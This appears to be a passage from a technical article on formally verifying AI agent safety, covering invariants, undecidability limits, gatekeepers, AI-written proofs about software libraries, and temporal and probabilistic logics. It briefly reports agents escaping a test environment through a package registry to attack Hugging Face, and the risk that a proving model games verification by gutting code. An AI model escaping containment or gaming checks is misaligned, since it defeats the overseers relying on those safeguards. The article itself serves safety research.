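The model also shows why the agent is safe. Counting up from 0 gives *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on, so *a* stands for the even numbers and *b* for the odd ones. R is true only of *a*, so the number of open transactions is always even. Being even is an *invariant*, which means that it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it excludes the forbidden states. For any model of clauses like these, the real states for which the model makes R true form an invariant, because the three clauses guarantee these three conditions.

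A finite model can distinguish only finitely many kinds of state, and some invariants need more. Suppose the agent counts open debits and open credits separately. It opens one of each together and closes one of each together, and the shop forbids open debits when there are no open credits:

- R(0, 0)
- ¬R(x, y) ∨ R(s(x), s(y))
- ¬R(s(x), s(y)) ∨ R(x, y)
- ¬R(s(x), 0)

The agent is safe because the numbers of open debits and credits are always equal, but no finite structure satisfies these clauses. In a finite structure, the same object must represent two different numbers, say 5 and 8. The agent can have five debits and five credits open, which the structure represents the same way as eight debits and five credits. Closing five of each then leaves three debits and no credits, which the last clause forbids.

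Saturation works here if the prover may resolve only on the heaviest literal of each clause. The only possible inference then gives ¬R(x, y) ∨ R(x, y), which is always true, so the prover discards it and stops. Under the same restriction, the prover stops on the even-number agent without making any inferences. But no such restriction can end the search for every safe system, because similar clauses can describe any two-counter machine.

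### Supplying an invariant

When the automatic methods fail, a person or an AI model can propose an invariant as a formula Inv(v). The prover then has three entailments to check:

- Start(v) → Inv(v)
- Inv(v) ∧ Step(v, w) → Inv(w)
- Inv(v) → ¬Bad(v)

Each of the three conditions concerns a single state or a single step, and none uses Reach. A refutation now proves the result the developer wants. If all three conditions follow from the description of the system, a fair search eventually finds the proofs.

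For the payment agent, the developer can define "even" with two rules: 0 is even, and s(x) is even exactly when x is not. The first rule is the first condition. Applying the second rule to 0 gives the third condition, that s(0) is not even. To prove the second condition, the prover assumes that some number k is even and s(s(k)) is not. By the second rule, s(k) must then be even, so k is not, which contradicts the assumption.

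The three conditions imply "never" by induction on the number of steps. This argument is the same for every system, so the prover does not have to find it. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses it to explain how a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs without going through them one by one.

Finding a good invariant is usually harder than checking it. A property can be true in every state that the agent reaches and still fail the second condition. Suppose the payment agent can also close two transactions at once. The property "the number of open transactions is not one" is true in every state it reaches. But a state with three open transactions also has this property, and closing two of them leaves one. The agent never reaches that state, but the proposed property doesn't exclude it, whereas "the number of open transactions is even" does.

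A failed check can therefore mean that the agent is unsafe, that the proposed invariant is too weak, or only that the prover needs more time. If the three conditions belong to a decidable fragment, the prover always gives an answer, and a countermodel shows the developer which step breaks the invariant. Padon and colleagues used this approach in their Paxos proofs.

### Finding an exploit and proving there is none

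Kang and Kim trace the difficulty of proving safety to the quantifier in the statement. Let Viol(P, x, n) mean that program P, given input x, does something forbidden within n steps. Anyone can check this by running P for n steps. "P is unsafe" is then a Σ₁ statement, ∃x ∃n Viol(P, x, n), and one exploit proves it. "P is safe" is a Π₁ statement, ∀x ∀n ¬Viol(P, x, n), and passing any number of tests does not prove it.

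"This theorem has a proof" is also a "there exists" statement, because a program can check any given proof in finite time. Kang and Kim use this to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents escaped from a test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that another AI system had produced. On their account, both systems used a model to propose candidates and a program to test them, by running an exploit or checking a proof. One success was enough in each case. But to rely on its test environment, OpenAI needed the opposite kind of statement, that *no* exploit existed.

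Suppose an AI model proposes possible exploits for a program, a checker tries each one, and the two together report "safe" if nothing has worked after a set number of attempts. Kang and Kim prove that this procedure wrongly reports "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is and however the developers compute the number of attempts. As with methods for confirming non-entailment, correcting the mistakes one by one can't eliminate them all.

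If the number of attempts is unlimited and the model eventually proposes every candidate, the procedure finds an exploit for every unsafe program. For a safe program, it runs forever. A better model changes the order of the candidates, and therefore how many exploits the procedure finds in a day, but whether a program is safe remains undecidable.

The result applies equally to a model that proposes invariants or proofs of safety. If none of its proposals passes the check, the developer still doesn't know whether a valid one exists, and some safe programs have no proof in a given mathematical theory. But a proposal that passes shows that the program is safe for every input and any number of steps. Trying candidates in a better order can greatly shorten the search, because the right invariant may be the model's tenth suggestion but the ten-billionth formula in an alphabetical list.

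Kang and Kim argue that such proofs are needed even with a sandbox, which confines a program while it runs, because a sandbox only blocks actions that pass through it. Someone still has to show that there is no other way out. In July the agents got out through a package registry, the one component of the test environment with limited internet access. Likewise, a gateway that checks refunds protects the shop only if the agent has no other way to pay customers.

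Kang and Kim recommend building a system whose safety is proved before it is deployed. The proof would still depend on four assumptions, including that the proof checker is sound. Their argument against testing is less convincing. They claim that even if a system has passed every test, nothing is assured about the next input, but they define "assured" to mean "proved". Tests can still be good evidence, especially about programs that nobody designed to get past them.

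### Secrets and promised answers

Some rules are harder to check than "never issue an unapproved refund". Pérez-Acle, whose gatekeeper reviews programs before they run, also considers two of these. A program obeys the confidentiality rule if it publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives, and the response rule if it eventually answers every request.

| Rule | Can a program confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
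|---|---|---|
| Never do something forbidden | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values for both secrets | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The proofs use programs whose behaviour depends on whether some other machine stops. For confidentiality, let the secret be 0 or 1:

- One program runs the machine and publishes the secret if the machine stops. It complies exactly when the machine runs forever.
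- Another program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs the machine first and publishes 0 only once the machine has stopped. It leaks the secret exactly when the machine runs forever, because it then publishes nothing for one secret and 0 for the other.

No method can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every leak. Either method would also be able to confirm that a machine runs forever in every case where it does, which is impossible.

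The response rule works similarly. A program that answers only after the machine stops breaks the rule exactly when the machine runs forever. For compliance, Pérez-Acle uses a program that receives a number n, runs the machine for n steps, and answers unless the machine has stopped by then. This program answers every request exactly when the machine never stops.

These results concern what an observer can see. In Pérez-Acle's model, the observer ignores timing and cannot tell a program that has stopped without answering from one that is still working. Other definitions of confidentiality, such as one that covers leaks through timing, could be easier or harder to check.

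He also describes exactly which rules about visible behaviour allow a checker to confirm every case of compliance. Roughly, whenever a program complies, some finite record of what it did must establish this, whatever it does later. "Call the audit log before writing anything, when given request 0" is such a rule. "Never open the safe" is not, because the program might open it at the next step, and "answer every customer" is not, because a finite record covers only finitely many customers. People who write rules for agents can sometimes use this, for instance by requiring a signed record before an action. But requiring a record of human approval does not guarantee that nobody gets around the approval process.

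An invariant does not prove that an agent eventually answers, since an agent that waits forever may satisfy it at every step. The usual remedy is to find a whole number that gets smaller with every step until the agent answers. For example, if an agent has 40 documents left to read and finishes one at each step, it can't read forever.

### Time limits and what a gatekeeper can guarantee

A time limit makes all three of Pérez-Acle's rules decidable, provided the response rule also covers only a fixed number of requests. But as described earlier, no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program than running the program up to the limit. A gatekeeper that must always be right might therefore as well run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

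Finite memory makes checking possible in principle, because a program that returns to an earlier state only repeats itself. But even one kilobyte allows 2^8192 states. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs at least roughly m bits itself. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program, but it must admit those the business needs and refuse certain others. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always answers can do both exactly when there is a decidable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs without an answer forever, the list doesn't have to be decidable, as long as the gatekeeper can eventually confirm each program on it.

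If the shop only needs to admit programs that load a fixed number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text and always give the right answer about them, even though no gatekeeper can recognise all safe programs. In *proof-carrying code*, a less trivial example, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, and the gatekeeper only checks the proof. Whoever writes the program then has the difficult task of producing the proof.

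Simple lists can exclude many safe systems. Pérez-Acle tested a list that admits a system only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It admitted 71.9% of all safe systems with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. Safety can be decided exactly for systems this small, so the list excluded safe systems because it was crude, not because of undecidability.

Any method that certifies only safe programs misses some of them. For any such method, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own safety certificate and does something forbidden if it finds one. If the method certified this program, it would be certifying an unsafe one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the method's own code. He built such programs for four simple certifiers, and none of the programs received a certificate or did anything forbidden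 in 100,000 steps.

Programs like this are rare among random ones. In his sample of 2.2 million, the unsafe programs typically did something forbidden within the first six steps. A test run of eight steps caught every unsafe program of length four but missed 30.2% of those of length 24, the longest in the sample. A run of 32 steps missed only 0.2% of those. Any fixed number of steps will eventually be too few as programs get longer, but for random programs the number needed seems to grow slowly.

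For confidentiality, by contrast, some mistakes remained however long the test. Between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, seemed to leak their secret at every test length from 64 steps up. In the longest test, of 4,096 steps, 5,434 compliant programs seemed to leak. All of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run had published more than the other, so the outputs looked different.

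The experiment makes it plausible that ordinary software, unlike code written to get past a gatekeeper, rarely runs into the theoretical limits. Recent proofs about real software support this.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and released the proofs for 32 of them. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs. It also found bugs that people had overlooked for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

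Someone first had to decide what to prove. Many libraries already have *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that make the program crash whenever it uses memory incorrectly.
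2. Another program combines the result with a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the harness never fails. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.
4. Rocq checks every step.

The resulting theorem is that the program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, for every input smaller than 64 MB and every response that the model of Linux allows. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, so their proofs also show that the two always match.

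There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of this size, so no computer could try them all. The theorem is a "for all" statement that testing can't establish, and it also guarantees that the program eventually finishes. This does not conflict with Pérez-Acle's results, which show that no method works for every program. The libraries were not written to defeat a verifier.

Claude could also change the code, so when it found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. A model could exploit this by rewriting a program to do almost nothing, so that it can't crash. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a change affected, and audited a log of all changes.

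The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 instructions, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to produce.

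For comparison, Lim and colleagues note that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. Kang and Kim are right that a better proposer doesn't change what is decidable, but in practice a better search order raised the number of verified programs from a few to more than a hundred.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, while most computers and phones use x86 or ARM processors. Other groups have started to verify code for those processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how AI agents were used to prove security properties of the unmodified ARM code of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including authentication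 and the secrecy of past messages after an attacker steals a key.

### One sequence of calls or all of them

Lim and colleagues object to the 123-library proofs mainly because a fuzz harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order. Their example is a small library that opens, reads and closes a block of data. The harness opens the block, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. This never fails, so the theorem about the harness is true.

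The same library can fail when a program reads twice. Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and the program requests 40 bytes each time. The library should compare the second request with the 24 bytes that remain, but it uses the total length, 64, and reads 16 bytes past the end. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to obtain data from other parts of memory.

The harnesses also leave out many functions. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs and found that the harnesses called 22.1% of a library's functions on average. They then used AI agents to write *verification harnesses* for the same libraries. These treat the input as a list of instructions to call functions in any order that the documentation allows, and they call 89.3% of the functions on average. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses those functions correctly, up to the limits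 on input size and on how the harness chooses arguments.

Such a proof needs an invariant, because the harness can call the functions any number of times and the library keeps state between calls. For the small library, the invariant is that the current position never lies beyond the end of the data. It holds when the data are opened, since the position is then 0. A correct read preserves it by advancing the position by at most the number of bytes that remain. The faulty read breaks it by moving the position from 40 to 80 in a block of 64 bytes. An attempt to prove the second condition would therefore reveal the bug, however many reads a program makes.

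Invariants for real libraries are much more complicated. They have to describe linked structures in memory, which part of the program may use each buffer, and how the library's internal state relates to the calls so far. Lim and colleagues have not proved their harnesses correct, and have published them as challenges for AI provers. They also used the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing and found new bugs.

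There is some evidence that AI agents can find invariants for software that keeps running. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The proof implies that no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel's memory, whatever the program does and however long it runs. If an AI agent ran as such a program, this guarantee would hold without anyone having to predict the agent's behaviour.

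The proof takes about 1.6 million lines for a kernel of 8,725 instructions. That is more than five times as many lines per instruction as for the libraries, although the total number of lines includes proofs about the programs that run on the kernel.

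## Arithmetic, time and probability in world models

The invariants in the previous section concerned numbers, such as how many transactions are open or how many bytes remain. World models also describe numbers, along with deadlines, probabilities, neural networks and physical machines. If a set of first-order rules entails a constraint, a fair search eventually finds a proof. For some of these richer subjects, no program is guaranteed to find a proof of every true constraint, because no proof system covers all the truths about them.

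### Whole numbers

To a prover, the symbols 0, s, + and × mean whatever the axioms allow. The standard axioms, called Peano arithmetic, state that 0 is not a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and how to add and multiply. They also include an induction axiom for every formula φ:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(s(x))) → ∀x φ(x)

There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can list them, so a fair search eventually proves everything that follows from them.

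Gödel proved in 1931 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove every truth about the whole numbers. The same holds for any consistent theory T that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. There is some statement about whole numbers that T can neither prove nor disprove, and either that statement or its negation is true. Adding the missing truth as an axiom produces a new theory that also fails to prove some truth. Truth about the whole numbers is therefore not even semi-decidable, because if a program could list all the truths, they could serve as the axioms of a theory that proves every one of them.

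Gödel also showed that T cannot prove its own consistency, so some safe agents cannot be proved safe in T. Suppose an agent goes through the proofs in T one by one and issues an unapproved refund if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the agent never finds one, so it is safe. But proving in T that the agent is safe would amount to proving in T that T is consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible.

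Every theory has its own agent of this kind. If we add the axiom "T is consistent" to T, the new theory proves the first agent safe but can't prove the safety of an agent that searches the new theory for contradictions. A developer who relies on proofs in T has little reason to reject the extra axiom. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Gödel's theorem that a verifier working in a fixed theory must either miss some genuine guarantees or issue false ones. That is correct, but it doesn't show that anybody needs the missing guarantees.

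### Unintended numbers

Gumbau Mezquita also writes that first-order logic "does not contain PA" (Peano arithmetic) because no first-order theory describes the whole numbers uniquely. The reason is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The axioms above are all first-order formulas, and a prover can use them like any others. The lack of a unique description means only that these axioms also have unintended models.

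To see why, we can add a constant c to Peano arithmetic, with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ s(0), c ≠ s(s(0)) and so on. Any contradiction would have a finite proof, which could use only finitely many of the new axioms. Those axioms all hold if c is a large enough ordinary number, so there is no contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, some structure therefore makes all the axioms true, and in it c is larger than every ordinary number.

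Such structures explain how a true statement can lack a proof. In one of them, the agent that searches for contradictions in T finds a contradiction after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number. No real agent can run for that many steps, but a statement follows from the axioms only if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. "The agent is safe" is false in this structure, so it does not follow from the axioms.

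Second-order logic, which also quantifies over sets, can exclude the unintended numbers, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that it has no complete proof system. A developer therefore has to choose between a complete prover for axioms that also allow unintended numbers and an exact description of the whole numbers without a complete prover.

### Real numbers

Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and "less than". It works by eliminating quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x. Repeating this removes every quantifier and leaves a statement about specific numbers that can be checked by calculation.

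Arithmetic over the real numbers is easier than arithmetic over the whole numbers, even though the reals include the whole numbers, because no formula in this language can define the set of whole numbers. The set defined by a formula with one free variable is always a finite collection of points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points.

A policy can easily destroy this advantage. Suppose it adds a predicate N of its own, with three rules:

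- N(0)
- ∀x (N(x) ↔ N(x + 1))
- ∀x (0 < x ∧ x < 1 → ¬N(x))

N is then true of a real number exactly when that number is an integer. We can use N to express any statement about integers, so no program can confirm everything that follows from such rules. This is one reason an SMT solver, which has arithmetic built in, may return "unknown" when a policy mixes numbers, quantifiers and predicates like Approved.

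### An argument from complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to derive a more general limit from the complexity of an agent's behaviour. The paper represents a single interaction as a string x that contains the input, the system's output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros, which a short program can print.

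Hasan proves that for any sound theory T and any large enough n, no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" has a proof in T. Suppose there were such proofs for arbitrarily large n. Given n, a short program could search T for the first such proof and print its x. If the program takes 10,000 bits plus the binary digits of n, then for n = 1,000,000 it has about 10,020 bits. This contradicts the proof it found, which shows that no program of a million bits or fewer can print x.

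The theorem does not support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. It rules out proving P(x) and K(x) > n together, and the difficult claim is K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in the 1970s that a fixed theory can prove such claims only up to some limit. P(x) may still be easy to prove on its own.

A policy might require refunds to stay below $500, and the input might include a million random characters from a customer. The interaction then has high Kolmogorov complexity, but a program can check it by reading one number. If a program can always determine whether an interaction complies with a policy, the steps of its calculation prove compliance for every compliant interaction, however complex. Hasan's conclusion does hold for policies that no program can check this way, for instance when the output is a program that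 must never do something forbidden, but this result already follows from undecidability, without Kolmogorov complexity.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This can save the verifier a lot of work, as with proof-carrying code, but the limit he describes would still apply, because nobody could attach a proof of P(x) if none existed in T.

### Time

Dalrymple and colleagues mention temporal logics among the languages for safety specifications. *First-order temporal logic* adds operators such as □ ("always from now on"), ◇ ("now or at some later moment") and W ("until, if ever"). The rule that every request eventually gets an answer becomes:

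□∀r (Requested(r) → ◇Answered(r))

In first-order temporal logic, a model is a sequence of first-order structures, one for each of the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. The moments are ordinary whole numbers by definition. This excludes unintended numbers, but it also means that no complete proof system exists.

Three formulas demonstrate the problem. Let Current(x) mean that an inspector is looking at object x:

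- At every moment, at most one object is current: □∀x∀y (Current(x) ∧ Current(y) → x = y)
- Every object is current at some moment: ∀x ◇Current(x)
- From some moment on, no object is current: ◇□∀x ¬Current(x)

If all three formulas are true, there are only finitely many objects, because the inspector looked at each of them before stopping. Any finite collection of objects can also satisfy the formulas. So a constraint that uses neither temporal operators nor the predicate Current follows from the three formulas exactly when it is true in every finite structure. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can confirm all such constraints, so none can confirm everything that temporal rules entail. Dixon, Fisher and colleagues state in *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* that this limit holds even with only two variables and one-place predicates.

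Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000), in *Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logics*, introduced a restriction that helps. In a *monodic* formula, whatever stands under a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The rule about answering requests is monodic. So is a version of the airline's rule that nobody may cancel a reservation v before checking whether the customer has flown:

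∀v (¬Cancel(v) W Checked(v))

"Whoever asks for a refund eventually receives it" is not monodic when written as □∀p∀r (Asked(p, r) → ◇Received(p, r)), because p and r are both free under ◇. A specification writer can often avoid this by treating each request as a single object that determines its customer.

The monodic restriction restores a complete proof system but not decidability, since monodic formulas still include first-order formulas without temporal operators. As Dixon and colleagues explain, decidability also requires the first-order part to belong to a decidable fragment, such as the guarded or the two-variable fragment. Functions and equality must generally be excluded as well. The three formulas about the inspector are all monodic, but the first uses equality, so the monodic restriction alone is not enough to exclude equality. *Monodic temporal resolution* mentions an exception,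 the guarded monodic fragment, which stays decidable with equality.

The memory needed to decide such formulas can grow exponentially with their length. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) shows that this remains true of the two-variable monodic fragment even if every run must end, as an agent's task normally does. If the run also has a fixed maximum number of steps, the complexity drops to NEXPTIME, the class of most of the decidable fragments described earlier.

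Dixon and colleagues reduce the computation needed by using the fact that, in many real systems, each object is in exactly one of several stages. If a refund can be at any of ten stages, ten unrelated one-place predicates would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each refund, but only ten of these are possible. They build this constraint into their logic and use it to verify systems with any number of identical processes, including some that exchange delayed messages. The logic has no predicates for relations between objects, however, so it can't express which manager approved which refund.

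### Probability

A quantitative guarantee might be that the probability of an unapproved refund stays below one in a million. In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, Halpern distinguishes two kinds of probability statement. The first concerns proportions of objects, such as "fewer than 1% of refunds lack approval", and the second concerns how likely a statement is to be true, with probabilities assigned to possible worlds. In general, there is no complete set of axioms for reasoning about either kind.

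Martín Abadi and Halpern measured how far these logics are from being semi-decidable, and *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) restates their results. Deciding whether a formula is valid is as hard as deciding whether statements that begin "for every collection of sets of whole numbers" are true, so even a device with access to every truth about whole numbers could not do it. For the possible-worlds version, a single one-place predicate is enough to make the problem this hard.

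Probabilities cause this difficulty because they can stand for the whole numbers. A formula can require that for every event there is another half as likely, which produces the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with one term for each whole number. Speranski and Grefenshtein build on this idea to show that the problem is just as hard when formulas cannot add or multiply probabilities. The problem becomes easier without variables for real numbers, but it still isn't semi-decidable.

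*Monodic Fragments of Probabilistic First-order Logic* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) gives a restriction for probability like the one for time. It forbids equality and variables for real numbers, and allows at most one free variable in each comparison of probabilities. A program can then list all valid formulas, and validity is decidable if the first-order part belongs to a suitable fragment, such as the guarded fragment.

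The refund guarantee satisfies this restriction. With w(φ) for the probability of φ, it becomes:

∀r (w(Issued(r) ∧ ¬∃p Approved(p, r)) < 1/1,000,000)

The comparison has only one free variable, r. Jung and colleagues prove that two other kinds of statement cannot be expressed. One compares two objects, as in "the new agent is less likely to fail than the old one", stated for every such pair of agents. The other gives a probability for a relation, such as the probability, for each p and r, that p approves r.

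Laskey (2009) instead lets probabilities belong to any number system that satisfies the first-order axioms for the real numbers. As with Peano arithmetic, allowing unintended models gives the logic a complete proof system. Whatever follows from the axioms also holds for ordinary probabilities, but a prover may be unable to prove some facts about them.

### Calculating the risk of one system

Guaranteed safe AI usually requires finding the probability of failure in one world model. This can be much easier than determining whether a statement about probability is valid in every possible model, which is rarely necessary.

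Suppose each request leads to an unapproved refund with probability 1/1,000,000, and the shop retires the agent after each request with probability 1/1,000. The probability v of an unapproved refund before retirement then satisfies v = 1/1,000,000 + (1 − 1/1,000,000 − 1/1,000) · v, so v = 1/1,001. Any world model with finitely many states and known probabilities leads to equations like this one if the agent's behaviour is known and its memory is finite.

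This no longer works in general if the world model is a program. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices as they run and may be capable of any computation. A verifier can run more and more of the possible choices and add up the probability of those that lead to harm. The total approaches the true risk from below, but no general method can determine how large the remaining gap is. For example, if a program causes harm only if some other machine stops, the risk is either 0 or 1, and confirming that it is 0 requires proving that the machine runs forever. For some safe systems, a verifier therefore cannot establish the sound upper bound that a level 9 guarantee requires.

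Another difficulty arises when the agent sees only part of the world. A refund agent, for example, can read a customer's messages but can't see whether someone has stolen the account. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, has finitely many hidden states, and after each action the agent receives an observation that may reveal little about the current state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues note in *Revelations* (2024) that problems of this kind are undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing.

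Replacing "success" with "harm" turns this into a safety question about an agent whose behaviour nobody knows in advance. A program can confirm that some plan is too dangerous by trying finite plans one after another and calculating the risk of each, but it can't always confirm that no plan is too dangerous.

There are several ways round this:

- **Pretend the agent sees everything.** An agent with more information can do at least as much harm, so the largest risk for an all-seeing agent is a sound upper bound for the real one. With full observation, this risk is easy to calculate, although the bound may be far too high.
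- **Limit the number of steps.** The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that it needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, report that this remains true when there are several possible world models and the plan must work in the worst of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again.
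- **Make the state visible now and then.** Belly and colleagues give exact algorithms for systems in which the agent is certain to keep regaining full knowledge of the state, for instance through resets that it can observe. Their method records which states are possible but ignores how likely each one is. It applies to rules that must hold with probability 1. For n hidden states there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to consider.

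### Neural networks and physical machines

Checking a neural network of fixed size is decidable in principle. In a common design, each unit outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs. A verifier can consider both cases for each unit and solve the resulting linear inequalities. With k units there are up to 2^k combinations, so checking them all is impractical for large networks.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can read texts of any length. In 2024, Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a text and classifies it, accepts at least one text. A verifier would face this kind of problem when checking whether a filter lets any dangerous message through. The three researchers proved that their problem is undecidable if the transformer calculates with unlimited precision, as theoretical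 work often assumes. With a fixed number of digits, it is decidable but can still be NEXPTIME-hard.

Real transformers have fixed precision and usually a maximum text length, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them directly, though they still have far too many possible inputs to test them all. But an agent with files of unlimited size can carry out any computation, whatever the precision of its network.

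Robots, vehicles and power stations combine software with quantities that change continuously. A *hybrid system* models both. It switches between modes, such as "heating" and "off", and in each mode equations describe how temperature or speed changes. Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that it is decidable whether such a system can reach a bad state if its only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed and can be reset. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that the problem becomes undecidable if the system can also pause its clocks. As with probabilities, a continuous quantity can store the number n as 1/2ⁿ, so a few of them can simulate a two-counter machine.

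Such encodings need perfect precision, which physical machines lack, so some tools allow a small error. They show either that the system is safe for a limited time or that it could become unsafe if its quantities were off by a chosen tolerance. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved that these relaxed questions are decidable for a broad class of equations if all quantities stay within fixed limits.

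Invariants also work for continuous change. Suppose a robot's velocity v decreases at a rate equal to v and must stay between −1 and 1. The rate of change of v² is then −2v², which is never positive, so a robot that starts within the limits stays within them. The proof requires checking ∀v (−2v² ≤ 0), and Tarski's algorithm can decide any condition of this type.

### Which tasks have a complete method

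The table lists the main verification tasks in their general form. For each semi-decidable task, it gives the answer that a program can always confirm when that answer is correct.

| Task | Logic or model | Status | Usual approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules guarantee a constraint? | First-order logic | Semi-decidable: yes | Decidable fragments, finite model builders |
| Do they guarantee it in every finite structure? | First-order logic on finite structures | Semi-decidable: no | A proof for all structures, or a size limit |
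| Is a statement true of the whole numbers? | Arithmetic with + and × | Neither | Proofs from Peano arithmetic or a stronger theory |
| Is a statement true of the real numbers? | Arithmetic with +, × and < | Decidable | Faster methods for special cases |
| The same, with the policy's own predicates | First-order logic over the real numbers | Neither | SMT solvers that may answer "unknown" |
| Can a program ever do something forbidden? | Transition systems | Semi-decidable: yes | Invariants, step limits |
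| Do temporal rules guarantee a constraint? | First-order temporal logic | Neither | Monodic formulas, a maximum number of steps |
| Is a statement about probability always true? | First-order probability logic | Neither | Monodic formulas, more general number systems |
| Can some plan cause harm with a probability above a threshold? | POMDP | Semi-decidable: yes | Full observation, a limited number of steps |
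| Does a transformer accept any text? | Transformer with unlimited precision | Semi-decidable: yes | Fixed precision and text length |
| Can a machine reach a bad state? | Hybrid system with constant rates of change | Semi-decidable: yes | Invariants, a small tolerance |

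## What a finished proof still leaves to trust

Even when a search ends with a proof, the prover has shown only that some formulas imply another formula. Whether a real agent is safe depends on more than that. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before "proved" means "safe":

- The verifier is sound, so it accepts only genuine proofs.
- The theory behind the proof is consistent.
- The definitions are adequate, so the proved formula expresses what people mean by "safe".
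- The model matches the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model leaves out.

A safety proof depends on a sound verifier, a consistent theory, adequate definitions and a formal description that matches the deployed system, and it can't establish any of these. Mathematicians also need the first three, but a theorem about prime numbers doesn't have to match a deployed system.

### Checking Vampire's proofs with a smaller program

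Vampire has about 200 inference rules, as well as the code that turns formulas into clauses. A mistake in any of this could produce a false proof, and the developers keep changing the program. It is safer to have Vampire write out its proof and let a much smaller program check every step. The checker can be simple because it doesn't need the sophisticated search that finding a proof takes. If Vampire makes an invalid inference, the checker rejects it.

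Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) use the proof assistant Lean as the checker. Lean includes many tools for constructing proofs, but only its *kernel*, a comparatively small program, decides whether a finished proof is correct. The method works as follows:

1. Vampire finds a refutation, then repeats its steps to recover details such as the unifier for each inference.
2. It writes a Lean file that states each inference as a small theorem of the form "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion".
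3. In each theorem, Lean substitutes the terms from the unifier for the variables. One of its automatic tools can usually prove what remains.
4. A final theorem combines the small ones into a proof that the rules imply the constraint.

In the proof of G1 (every refund has an approver who is not an AI), one step derived that f(k), the approver of refund k, is a manager. The small theorem for that step has two premises, A2 and Approved(f(k), k). After the substitution, A2 becomes "if f(k) approved k, then f(k) is a manager", and the conclusion follows immediately.

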